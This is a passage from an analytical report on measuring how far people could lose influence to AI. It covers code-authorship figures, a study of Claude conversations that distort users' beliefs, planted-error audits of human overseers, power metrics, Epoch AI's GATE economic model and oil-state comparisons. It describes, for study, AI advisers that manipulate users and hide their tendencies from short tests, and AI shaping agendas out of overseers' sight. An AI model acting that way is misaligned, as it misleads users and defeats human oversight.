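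They acknowledge a more basic problem, which is that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points to measure their degree of alignment", where alignment means how far a system does what people want. Climate scientists can compare today's temperature with that of 1850–1900, and a degree means the same now as it did then. But no large society has ever run without human labour, so nobody knows what the bottom of a scale of human influence would look like. Culture also shapes what people want. If AI systems come to shape culture, people may learn to want what they get, and would then say in a survey that society serves them well.

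### Use, control, understanding and reversibility

An indicator of disempowerment might track how much people use AI, how far they control outcomes, how well they understand them, or whether they could reverse course. These can change independently. For example, a town council might have an AI system draft its budget. Its AI use is the share of the budget that the system drafts. The council controls the budget if it changes when councillors want it to, and understands it if they can explain why the library lost money or predict next year's draft. It can reverse course if its staff could write the next budget without the system.

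The council could have the system draft every line of the budget and still keep control by setting the priorities and sending back drafts it disliked. It could keep control for years after the last employee who knew how to write a budget had retired, but only as long as the system worked and the supplier's terms stayed acceptable.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, argues that many proposed measures don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. This criticism applies to much of the table, since AI's shares of output, popular content and government work all measure how much AI is used. The indicators for corporate decisions, unsupervised spending and the effectiveness of voting come closer to measuring control. The complexity of legislation affects whether people can understand their laws, though laws were hard to read long before AI. None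 of the indicators directly shows whether people could reverse course, even though the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear most is an effectively irreversible loss of influence.

### Who writes the code

Two figures from October 2026 show that people can use AI heavily and still keep much of the control. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. The figure comes from its papers for a public sale of shares, which include *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Google DeepMind reported that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

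Both figures could describe the same company, although one sounds as if people have almost stopped programming and the other as if they still do most of it. Suppose a company makes 100 changes of 100 lines each. In 88 of them, an engineer tells the AI what to do and writes five of the lines. In the other 12 changes, the AI does everything. The AI therefore writes 95.6 per cent of the code, while a human is involved in 88 per cent of the changes.

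Anthropic's figure measures use, so it would be the same whether engineers checked every line or none. DeepMind's figure comes closer to measuring control, but steering could mean anything from designing a program to typing a one-line request. Counting changes also gives a change to a button's colour the same weight as a change to a safety test, so the 12 per cent of changes made without human involvement could be trivial or critical.

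Neither figure shows whether the engineers understand the code or could manage without AI, but another number in Anthropic's filing is a hint about the second question. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. At the 2024 pace, one day's code would take more than nine working weeks to write. Some of that code may be unnecessary, but a company that relies on the rest can't easily go back to the 2024 pace.

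None of this determines who holds power at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Who writes the code and who controls the company can change independently, so Claude could write all the code while the founders kept control.

Anthropic has also published an estimate that comes closer to measuring power. In September 2026 it said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development the month before, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The news report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* covered the estimate. Leading a project usually gives someone more influence over it than typing the code does. But this estimate of Anthropic's reliance on AI itself depended on ratings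 from the company's own models.

### A week of Claude conversations

The largest study of disempowerment in practice, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked at individual users. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

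They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince this person that the land is only scrub, push them to put economic needs above nature when they don't believe that, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

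A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such harm. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe.

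| What they looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations on relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations on software development | below 1% |

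These rates are low, but for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 a day. The rates are also rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but moderate and severe are only one level apart, so the true rate of severe cases could be quite different. And because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they would miss anyone who followed bad advice and never came back to say so.

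They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that year, but they couldn't tell whether this was because Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different kinds of users were leaving ratings.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This was true even when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, though not when they had acted in ways they regretted. A company that used customer satisfaction to check for disempowerment could therefore mistake a rise in disempowerment for an improvement.

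The study doesn't measure people's influence over society. By its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless people need that skill to understand the world or act on their values. For example, someone with satellite navigation can get where they want to go without learning to steer by the stars. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a link to the larger problem. People working with AI may outcompete people working without it, and if their work reflects human values less well, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want.

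### Whether overseers check or only sign

Counting how often humans take part in decisions means little if they approve whatever they see. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing them by sending them cases they ought to flag. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of harmless bags. Suppose bank staff review 10,000 loan decisions by an AI system, and a tester plants 100 that are clearly wrong. Staff who catch 95 of them are really checking, while staff who catch five are rubber-stamping, but in both cases the records would list every loan as reviewed by a person.

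The post reports no trial of the idea, but a case in South Korea suggests what one might find. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes how Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people thought the slogan, which an AI tool had allegedly produced, mocked the country's pro-democracy movement, and the chief executive lost their job. Seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments and nobody raised the historical problem. An indicator that counted human approvals would have given this campaign a high score.

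Planted errors might not have prevented the scandal, however, because someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval. A commenter on the post points out that such tests mostly catch the kinds of failure testers expect. They also don't show what happens after a reviewer raises a problem, when an organisation may respond slowly or worry about liability. The tester also has to know the right answer, which will be harder for work that people can no longer check themselves.

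### Power as the goals a person can reach

Other researchers have tried to define power mathematically. A 2005 measure called "empowerment" captures how much a person's choice of action can affect what happens next. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues later proposed POWER, which averages how well someone could do across many possible goals.

Both measures can give a high score to someone who doesn't know how to use their options. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. This person could in principle bring about almost anything, but isn't powerful in any useful sense.

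Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to allow for what people know. Heitzig works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. With the exponent they suggest, their measure is

power = log₂ (sum over all possible goals of V²)

V is the probability that a person who pursues a goal will reach it, given what they know and how others behave. Squaring V rewards reliability:

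| Situation | Sum of V² | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Eight labelled buttons, each with a different certain result | 8 × 1² = 8 | 3 |
| A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all | 4 × (½)² = 1 | 0 |
| The same eight buttons without labels, pressed at random | 8 × (⅛)² = ⅛ | −3 |

The 2005 measure gives the remote control a score of 3 with or without labels. Heitzig and Potham designed their measure as an objective for AI systems, and an AI scores higher on it by "properly labelling its buttons".

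To apply the measure to a whole population, they have to decide how to combine different people's power. In the version they suggest, raising someone from 0 to 1 adds eight times as much to the total as raising someone from 3 to 4. This weighting protects people who have little power, but it is a value judgement, like an economist's choice of how much more a dollar matters to the poor than to the rich. Calculating the total for a real country would also require a model of everything its people might want and their chances of getting it.

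Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines power as what a person can still guarantee, whatever an AI adviser tells them. Oberman's example is a driver who starts by checking an assistant's directions, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. In the model, reliance is the share of behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes with each round:

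next reliance = (1 − d) × reliance + h × (1 − reliance)

Here d is how fast the habit fades and h is how strongly the adviser's messages build it. If d is 0.05 and h is 0.1, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice about 54 per cent of the time after ten rounds, and eventually two-thirds of the time.

Disempowerment is then the gap between what the person could have achieved alone at the start and what their behaviour can be expected to achieve now. This provides the kind of reference point that Kulveit and colleagues lack, but only for one person whose goals stay the same. The baseline also stays fixed at what the person could first achieve alone, even if their skills have faded since.

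The model shows why testing an adviser briefly can mislead. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser that seeks approval benefits from building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15, so a tester who stopped after 15 would find no problem.

### Control at the scale of humanity

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, people don't have to control AI systems as long as they can keep setting and achieving their own goals. To do this, they must be able to change their goals, notice what is happening, decide how to respond, act, and cope with disturbances. The goals of different parts of society must also be compatible enough. Humanity exercised this kind of control when it phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

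The definition suggests things to measure, though it doesn't produce a score. One is how many institutions depend on the same few AI models and could therefore make the same mistake at once. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied nearly 90% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software.

They also describe a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. So people may be able to switch off a technology without undoing its effect on their goals. Chin and colleagues regard some loss of control as normal and care more about whether people can recover from it.

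Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, build this distinction into their notation. They represent human agency as a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). A separate number gives the probability that people will keep or regain their agency after a hazardous process. People who hand over decisions in an emergency might score low on agency but have a good chance of recovering it. People who still make every important decision might score high on agency but be unlikely to keep it if they are dismantling the institutions that let them change course.

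Sienicki and Sienicki say their range from 0 to 1 is "not a calibrated scale", and they give no procedure for placing a real society on it. They also do not say how to count influence that is unevenly spread. If a few hundred people directed every AI system and nobody else had any say, one observer could put human agency near 1 because humans were still in charge, while another could put it near 0.

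## Whether economic models of AI could play the part of climate models

Nobody has a calibrated scale for human influence over society, but economists already model one change that could erode it, the replacement of human work by AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has built one such model. In *GATE*, Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) call it an "integrated assessment model for AI automation", a label adapted from climate economics. The model, Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE), is on a website where anyone can change its settings and see the results.

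### From chips to output

Like Nordhaus's DICE model, GATE represents the world as a single economy with a feedback loop. Part of each year's output pays for computer chips and for research into better chips and software. This builds up a stock of "effective compute", C:

C = Q × S

Q is the number of operations that the world's chips can perform in a year. S is how much one operation achieves compared with 2025, since better software gets more out of the same chips. The starting price is based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations a second and costs about $40,000, so one dollar buys the capacity for roughly 10^18 operations a year. Research lowers the price, but with diminishing returns. In the default settings, doubling spending on chip research speeds up progress by only about 10 per cent.

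Some of this compute goes into training AI systems. The amount behind the largest system, X, determines the share of all work tasks that AI can do, f:

f = 10% + 90% × (log X − log X₀) ÷ (log X₁ − log X₀)

The share of tasks that AI can do starts to rise from its initial 10 per cent when compute reaches X₀, and it reaches 100 per cent at X₁. By default X₁ is 10^36.5 operations, which puts X₀ at about 10^30.6. Between the two, each tenfold increase in compute lets AI do another 15 per cent of all tasks.

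The rest of the compute runs the AI systems. Dividing the compute available for a task by the amount needed to match one person gives the number of AI workers on that task. Output, Y, is then

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35, where T = (average of W^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

K is ordinary capital such as machines and buildings, A is a fixed level of productivity, and W is the number of workers on a task, human and AI together. The default value of ρ is −0.65, and because it is negative, plenty of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another, just as an airline with unlimited booking agents still needs pilots. Suppose AI workers become unlimited for half of all tasks while capital stays the same. Output doubles if the people who used to do those tasks can't move to the remaining ones, and roughly triples if they do.

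An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximise the discounted well-being of an average household, much as in DICE. Erdil and colleagues discount well-being at 5 per cent a year. They took this figure from studies of the rates that governments apply to money, so they seem to have confused discounting money with discounting well-being, as some commentators did with the Stern review. With a rate near Nordhaus's 1 per cent, the planner would give more weight to future well-being and probably invest even more in AI.

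### A run with 23 per cent growth

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a model run with default settings in which the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3 per cent a year. Growth can pass 20 per cent when AI does only 30 per cent of tasks. The model's planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, whereas the big AI firms spent about $200 billion in 2024.

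Potlogea and Ho consider the growth figure for 2027 extremely unlikely, so they tried three changes to the model that should slow the economy down. In one, research is less productive because developers capture only part of its benefits. In another, investors believe there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will never do more than 30 per cent of tasks. In the third, people can't change tasks when AI takes over their work. With all three, growth still reaches 12 per cent a year by the time AI does 40 per cent of tasks. The first two changes together lower the initial investment only to about 15 per cent of output, and Potlogea and Ho can't explain the rest of the gap between the model and reality.

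Erdil and colleagues list many simplifications that could be responsible. In the model, a single planner replaces competing companies, people either change tasks instantly or never work again, no new kinds of work appear, and training data never runs short. Productivity outside AI doesn't improve, which makes growth too slow. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), adds that AI software in the model can replace people at every task without robots, which makes growth too fast. The model also produces no wages, prices or interest rates, so it can't show what happens to anyone's pay.

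### Where the comparison with climate models holds

Epoch AI uses the climate modellers' term but doesn't match the parts of its model to theirs. The pairing in this table and the judgements based on it are this report's own analysis.

| Climate model | GATE | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Output causes emissions | Output pays for computing | Emissions are a by-product, investment is a choice |
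| CO2 builds up in the air | Chips build up a stock of computing | CO2 lasts for centuries, while the chip stock loses 30% a year |
| CO2 warms the world | Computing lets AI do more tasks | The physics of CO2 is much better understood |
| Warming lowers output | Automation raises output | One loop dampens itself, the other feeds itself |
| Discounted well-being | Discounted well-being | GATE includes no harm from AI |

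The best-grounded link in GATE is from money to computing, because chips have prices and measurable speeds. There is also good evidence for scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI systems improve with more computing. But a scaling law typically predicts how well a system does at something like guessing the next word of a text. It doesn't predict what share of the world's work the system can do.

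The link from computing to tasks therefore occupies the place of the physics of CO2 but has a basis more like that of the damage function. In both cases modellers chose a convenient curve and extended it far beyond their evidence. The likely range for the warming caused by a tonne of CO2 spans a factor of a little over two. Erdil and colleagues allow anything from 10^33 to 10^41 operations for full automation, a factor of 100 million. Their default comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that drew on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. If a company trained a system with 10^33 operations, their equation would give these results:

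| Operations needed for full automation | Share of tasks AI could do |
|---|---|
| 10^33 | 100% |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 47% |
| 10^41 | 14% |

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin made the same complaint on their podcast, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. They found no real justification for the shape of the curve. When Fradkin changed the setting for how early automation starts, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028, although "no one has a clue about this parameter".

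The evidence for the value of ρ is also weak. Erdil and colleagues derived it from studies of how easily companies substitute machines for workers, but in GATE it describes how easily one task substitutes for another. Benzell wondered how anyone would begin to estimate this for tasks like trimming a hedge and driving a bus.

Errors also distort the results more in GATE than in a climate model. In DICE, an overestimate of warming lowers output, which slightly reduces emissions and therefore warming. In GATE, by contrast, an overestimate of automation raises output, which pays for more computing and leads to still more automation.

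### What the planner leaves out

GATE has no variable for human influence over companies, culture or governments. The closest is the share of tasks that AI can do, which doesn't show who decides what the AI does. An adviser could cap the size of training runs in the model, much as a pathway modeller caps emissions, and calculate the output lost. But the model would show no benefit from the cap, because more automation never hurts anyone in it. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, suggested studying harms that companies don't take into account when they invest, such as political instability and the loss of control over weapons.

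A variable for influence would also conflict with GATE's planner, which runs the whole economy for the benefit of an average household. When AI does all the work, that household becomes very rich. Because the planner is assumed to run the economy for people's benefit even when their work is no longer needed, GATE rules out gradual disempowerment by assumption.

Other economists may be getting closer. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites a white paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that simulates AI's effects on "economic power" as well as on growth and welfare. However, economic power is only one part of the influence people could lose.

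### Pay when AI can do everything

Some growth models do include wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work and computing keeps getting more plentiful. In the long run, people in this economy earn what it would cost to reproduce their work with computing. If an hour of translation takes $5 of computing, no client will pay a human translator more than $5 for the same result.

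Workers can end up with almost none of the income even if their pay doesn't fall. Suppose all human work is worth as much as 100 units of computing. If the world also has 100 units of actual computing, workers earn half of all income. If it has 9,900, they earn 1 per cent, although each worker is paid as much as before. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income eventually falls to zero.

People may keep some jobs in this world, but only because those jobs don't hold back growth. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason. But growth continues to depend on human labour if the model includes an essential physical task that no amount of computing can do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to Restrepo, adds such a task. Its title refers to the observation that machines struggle with physical skills that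 people find easy.

GATE's equation for output can show how much this assumption matters. The next table gives the share of output that people would earn if employers paid them what their work adds. These are new calculations, not Epoch AI's results, and they assume that everyone moves to the human tasks, if there are any.

| AI workers for each person who used to do a task | AI can do 99% of tasks | AI can do all tasks |
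|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 0.06% |
| 1 million | 52% | less than 0.0001% |
| Unlimited | 65% | 0% |

In the middle column, people's share collapses with a thousand AI workers per task, because AI then does most of what the economy needs. It recovers with a million, because almost everything is then abundant except the remaining human work, and the price of that work rises sharply. In the last column, no scarce work remains that only people can do, so their share disappears. The difference between the two columns comes from the last 1 per cent of tasks, and nobody knows whether AI will be able to do them.

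The row for 1,000 AI workers also shows why wages alone would be a poor warning sign. If AI can do 99 per cent of tasks and capital stays the same, pay per person almost quadruples while labour's share falls from 65 to 2.8 per cent. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) find a milder version of this pattern in data from twelve industrialised countries. They estimate that further automation would raise wages but lower labour's share, and they expect this to cause serious social and political difficulties. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds that labour's share falls under much weaker conditions than those needed for wages to fall. Rising pay with a shrinking share is relative disempowerment, at least in the economy. Whether people would also lose political influence depends on institutions such as voting, which these models leave out.

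### Discipline or undue authority

The main argument for a rough model is that it forces people to say exactly what they disagree about. Golub writes that GATE's equations give economists "a starting point to argue about". Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks, such as the shortage of pilots in the airline example, to slow growth much more than they did in the model. A sceptic who still thinks bottlenecks would slow growth that much has to say which equation is wrong, as Benzell did when he objected that every pair of tasks has the same ρ.

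But the range of settings can also determine the result without users noticing. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the website allows and still got growth of 10 per cent in 2030. Someone who tried every setting might think that all reasonable assumptions lead to explosive growth, when the designers had excluded the assumptions that don't. Potlogea and Ho come close to making this mistake. They conclude that the views of confident sceptics are very hard to justify, because the model still produces fast growth after so many changes. They are also somewhat reassured that critics attack the model from both sides. Both arguments are weak when the model's planner invests more than a hundred times what companies actually spend and nobody can explain why.

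In its documentation, Epoch AI recommends GATE for broad patterns and calls the model's numbers "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". The advice is sound, but people repeat numbers more readily than caveats. For example, the podcast's introduction leads with the 23 per cent figure. Pindyck's complaint that climate damage functions turn guesses into dollars applies more strongly to GATE, because it has no equivalent of the well-tested climate physics that accompanies a damage function.

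That could improve. In its report on 2025, Epoch AI says the model still needs calibrating against real-world data. Erdil and colleagues would like to add wages and interest rates, partly because markets react to expectations and could reveal errors early. For now, GATE is useful for showing which assumptions matter, such as whether humans keep doing the last few tasks. It is a poor basis for a legal limit on the size of training runs, because its authors can't estimate how much computing full automation would take to within a factor of 100 million.

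## Whether a threshold for disempowerment could be defined, or would mislead

Kulveit and colleagues ask researchers to look for thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, but don't propose any. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) repeat the call in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and note that a formal definition is still missing.

A threshold for disempowerment could be a tipping point, which researchers would have to discover, or a limit, which governments would have to choose, as they did with 2°C of warming.

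### Models with a tipping point

MIT summarises a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar that has a true tipping point. The model concerns a society's general knowledge, such as how financial markets work. People add to this knowledge while learning for their own purposes, for instance when a programmer fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online. If an AI system gives them good personal advice, they have less reason to learn, so they add less. General knowledge also goes out of date, and people keep renewing it only while there is enough of it to make learning worthwhile. If it falls below that critical level, learning and knowledge shrink together.

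In the model, the remedy is to ban AI of this kind until knowledge has recovered, then permanently cap its accuracy. Falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show how close any real society is to the critical level.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) study power directly by looking at "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a question if they agree. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, and there are ten such groups of three. If AI systems take over two of the seats, people still hold the majority, but nine of the ten groups now include an AI. If the two AI systems always vote alike, they need only one human ally to win, while the people can outvote them only if all three agree.

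Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the size, membership and distribution of the smallest decisive groups. Their model has an end state in which one such group decides everything. In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from that state. AI systems would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. These reasons are plausible, but they are assumptions about the world and don't follow from counting decisive groups.

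*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a future where elections continue but representatives only ratify what algorithms recommend. Sahoo assumes a critical level of human institutional capacity below which restoring it becomes hard. Such a tipping point is possible, but nobody has located one in a real society, so a government that wanted a threshold today would have to choose it.

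### What a limit would need

The argument for choosing a limit assumes that people share a goal, that some measurable quantity tracks it, that researchers know how people's actions change that quantity, that some level of it is worth defending, and that someone can act before that level is crossed. Most of these assumptions hold fairly well for the climate limit, though governments have often failed to act.

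People probably share the general goal of keeping human influence, but Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives. Its goals emerge from billions of people, through culture and markets. Governments faced the same difficulty in 1992 and still signed a climate treaty, so a vague goal is enough to start with. However, they disagree more about AI than they did about climate. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries want an international body to monitor AI safety, and that the EU supports the proposal. The United States opposes international regulation, and its president has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax".

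A measurable quantity for disempowerment is hard to find. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not another that looked the same from outside. The inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off, and experts on both sides could check the measurement. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring how much influence people have.

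The link from actions to influence is the weakest premise. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a billion tonnes of CO2 will cause, but nobody can estimate how much less a government will listen to its citizens if companies automate another 5 per cent of jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for saying too little about the social systems they rely on. The criticism is fair, though it would also apply to most theories of political power.

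To choose a level of human influence worth defending, people would have to know how much they have now. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an online post, objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume today's institutions serve people reasonably well. If those institutions already serve many people badly, a limit set at the present level of influence would preserve that failure.

The last premise has some support in Europe. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce rules on the most advanced AI models. Providers of these models must take measures against several risks, including the loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). But Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates the models has 36 staff.

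### Labour's share of income

Knutti and colleagues preferred temperature because it is related to harm, well observed, attributable to human activity, controllable and easy to explain. Possible measures of disempowerment can be tested against the same criteria.

Statistical offices already publish labour's share of income, and most people can understand it. It also tracks one source of influence, since employers who need workers have to give some weight to what those workers want.

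A change in labour's share is much harder to interpret. The share can fall because of trade, rising rents or weaker unions, with no AI involved. It can also stay the same while most people lose out. Suppose 100 workers earn 60 per cent of a country's income. If 90 of them lose their jobs and the other ten earn as much as all 100 did before, labour's share is still 60 per cent.

The share may also reverse direction. In the calculation based on Epoch AI's model, where AI could do 99 per cent of tasks, labour's share collapsed and then climbed back above half as AI workers became more plentiful. A limit of 50 per cent would have indicated danger and then safety, although people were doing the same 1 per cent of tasks throughout.

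### Revenue from taxing people's work

A government that depends on taxes from people's work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. The share of its revenue that comes from those taxes is therefore a more direct indicator of people's political influence than labour's share of income.

Suppose a government collects 100 units a year, 60 of them from taxing work. It then starts to collect another 100 a year from AI companies. Workers pay as much as before, but their share of revenue has fallen to 30 per cent. If they all stopped working, the government would now lose 30 per cent of its revenue instead of 60.

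Finance ministries can measure this share well and change it easily, which also makes it easy to manipulate. A government could replace part of its income tax with a sales tax, and the share would fall even though the same people were paying. It could also raise the share by taxing AI companies less, though this would give workers little or no extra power.

The best reason to take this measure seriously comes from countries that live on oil.

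### What happened in oil states

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that lives on AI revenue to those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which get most of their income from oil. It claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are high. Both are closer to relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed.

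Political Violence at Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning* (2018) sums up the theory as "no taxation, no representation". A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, spend generously and pay the army well, so fewer people demand a say and the ruler can more easily ignore those who do.

Researchers have disputed whether this happens. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to study how each country changed as its dependence on natural resources rose or fell. Earlier researchers had mostly compared oil-rich countries with others, which may differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo found no link between resource dependence and authoritarian rule, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight seemed to become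 less democratic as resource wealth grew.

Michael Ross had long argued that oil helps autocrats stay in power. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) used the same data as Haber and Menaldo and made two main objections. First, Haber and Menaldo had studied resource-rich countries without a comparison group. Oil states became slightly more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the rest of the world moved much further toward democracy. Second, most of the data came from years when oil hardly mattered. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949.

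Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent in 1974. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at about the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Lall, who filled in missing data with statistical estimates, also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy only after governments had taken control.

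Ross's argument is more convincing for the period since 1980. Haber and Menaldo were right that no such pattern runs through the whole two centuries, but the theory is about governments that receive oil revenue, and most of them didn't receive it until the 1970s. Political Violence at a Glance raises the end of the Cold War as another possible cause. Andersen and Ross find that oil states and other countries diverged in the late 1970s or early 1980s, before the Cold War ended. But most of the later years in their data come after the Cold War, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

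Prichard, Salardi and Segal's *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018) is the study closest to the proposed measure. They used much better data on government revenue and found that resource wealth harmed democracy mainly by changing the composition of that revenue. The effect took a long time to appear, so a fall in the share of revenue that comes from taxing people could give early warning, before elections or courts had visibly changed.

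None of this gives a level to defend. Andersen and Ross think autocratic oil states passed a "critical threshold" of financial power in the mid to late 1970s, but say they cannot prove it. The effect they find is also modest. They estimate that oil income explains about 4.5 per cent of the changes in democracy scores within authoritarian oil states after 1984.

It is also uncertain whether the result applies to democracies. Ross (2013) concludes in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, and Andersen and Ross cite studies that find no average effect on democracies. Prichard and colleagues partly disagree, finding that resource wealth works against democracy as well as keeping existing governments in place. For a country like Germany or Canada, this disagreement matters more than Ross's disagreement with Haber and Menaldo.

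Oil states can recover some of what they lost. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least a decade. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in those decades, so a better measure is the gain relative to the general trend, which was about 9 percentage points after 15 years. They remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

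This is evidence against a point of no return, at least for oil. But the recovery began because the oil was running out and governments had to manage with less revenue. AI systems won't run out like oil. People in oil states could also still run a business or a ministry, while people who had relied on AI for decades might not be able to.

The comparison also assumes that a government can collect the profits from AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) examines a country where a foreign company runs the AI systems, charges local businesses a licence fee and books the profit abroad. Even with a 15 per cent tax on robots, profits worth about 13 per cent of the country's output still leave each year. The government can tax these profits only through a levy on AI revenue or a tax on the licence fee. Without either, it would resemble an oil state before the 1970s. It would lose revenue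 from workers without gaining another source, and would probably become dependent on the foreign company rather than independent of its citizens. The same low share of revenue from work could therefore describe a government that has enough other income not to need its people, or one that lacks the money to serve them.

### Planted errors that people catch

To test whether human overseers are really checking an AI system's decisions, an employer can plant a known number of errors among them and count how many the overseers catch. This is better than counting how often people overrule the system, which Boudreaux suggests watching, because that rate also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a system gets 10 per cent of cases wrong and its overseers correct every mistake. If a better version gets only 1 per cent wrong, they will overrule it a tenth as often while being just as careful.

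However, the result depends on how hard the errors are to spot. One hospital could catch 95 per cent of obvious mistakes and another only 60 per cent of subtle ones, yet the second might have the better doctors. A national minimum of, for example, 90 per cent would need a standard test, which staff would soon learn to recognise. Small tests are also imprecise. If overseers catch 90 of 100 errors, their true rate could be anywhere from about 83 to 94 per cent.

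Employers can improve the rate directly by giving people more time or training. But the test covers only the decisions that reach those people. Boudreaux worries most about what he calls agenda control, where AI shapes the options before anyone votes. For example, a minister choosing between three plans may catch every error in them and never learn that the system rejected a fourth.

### Time to run without AI

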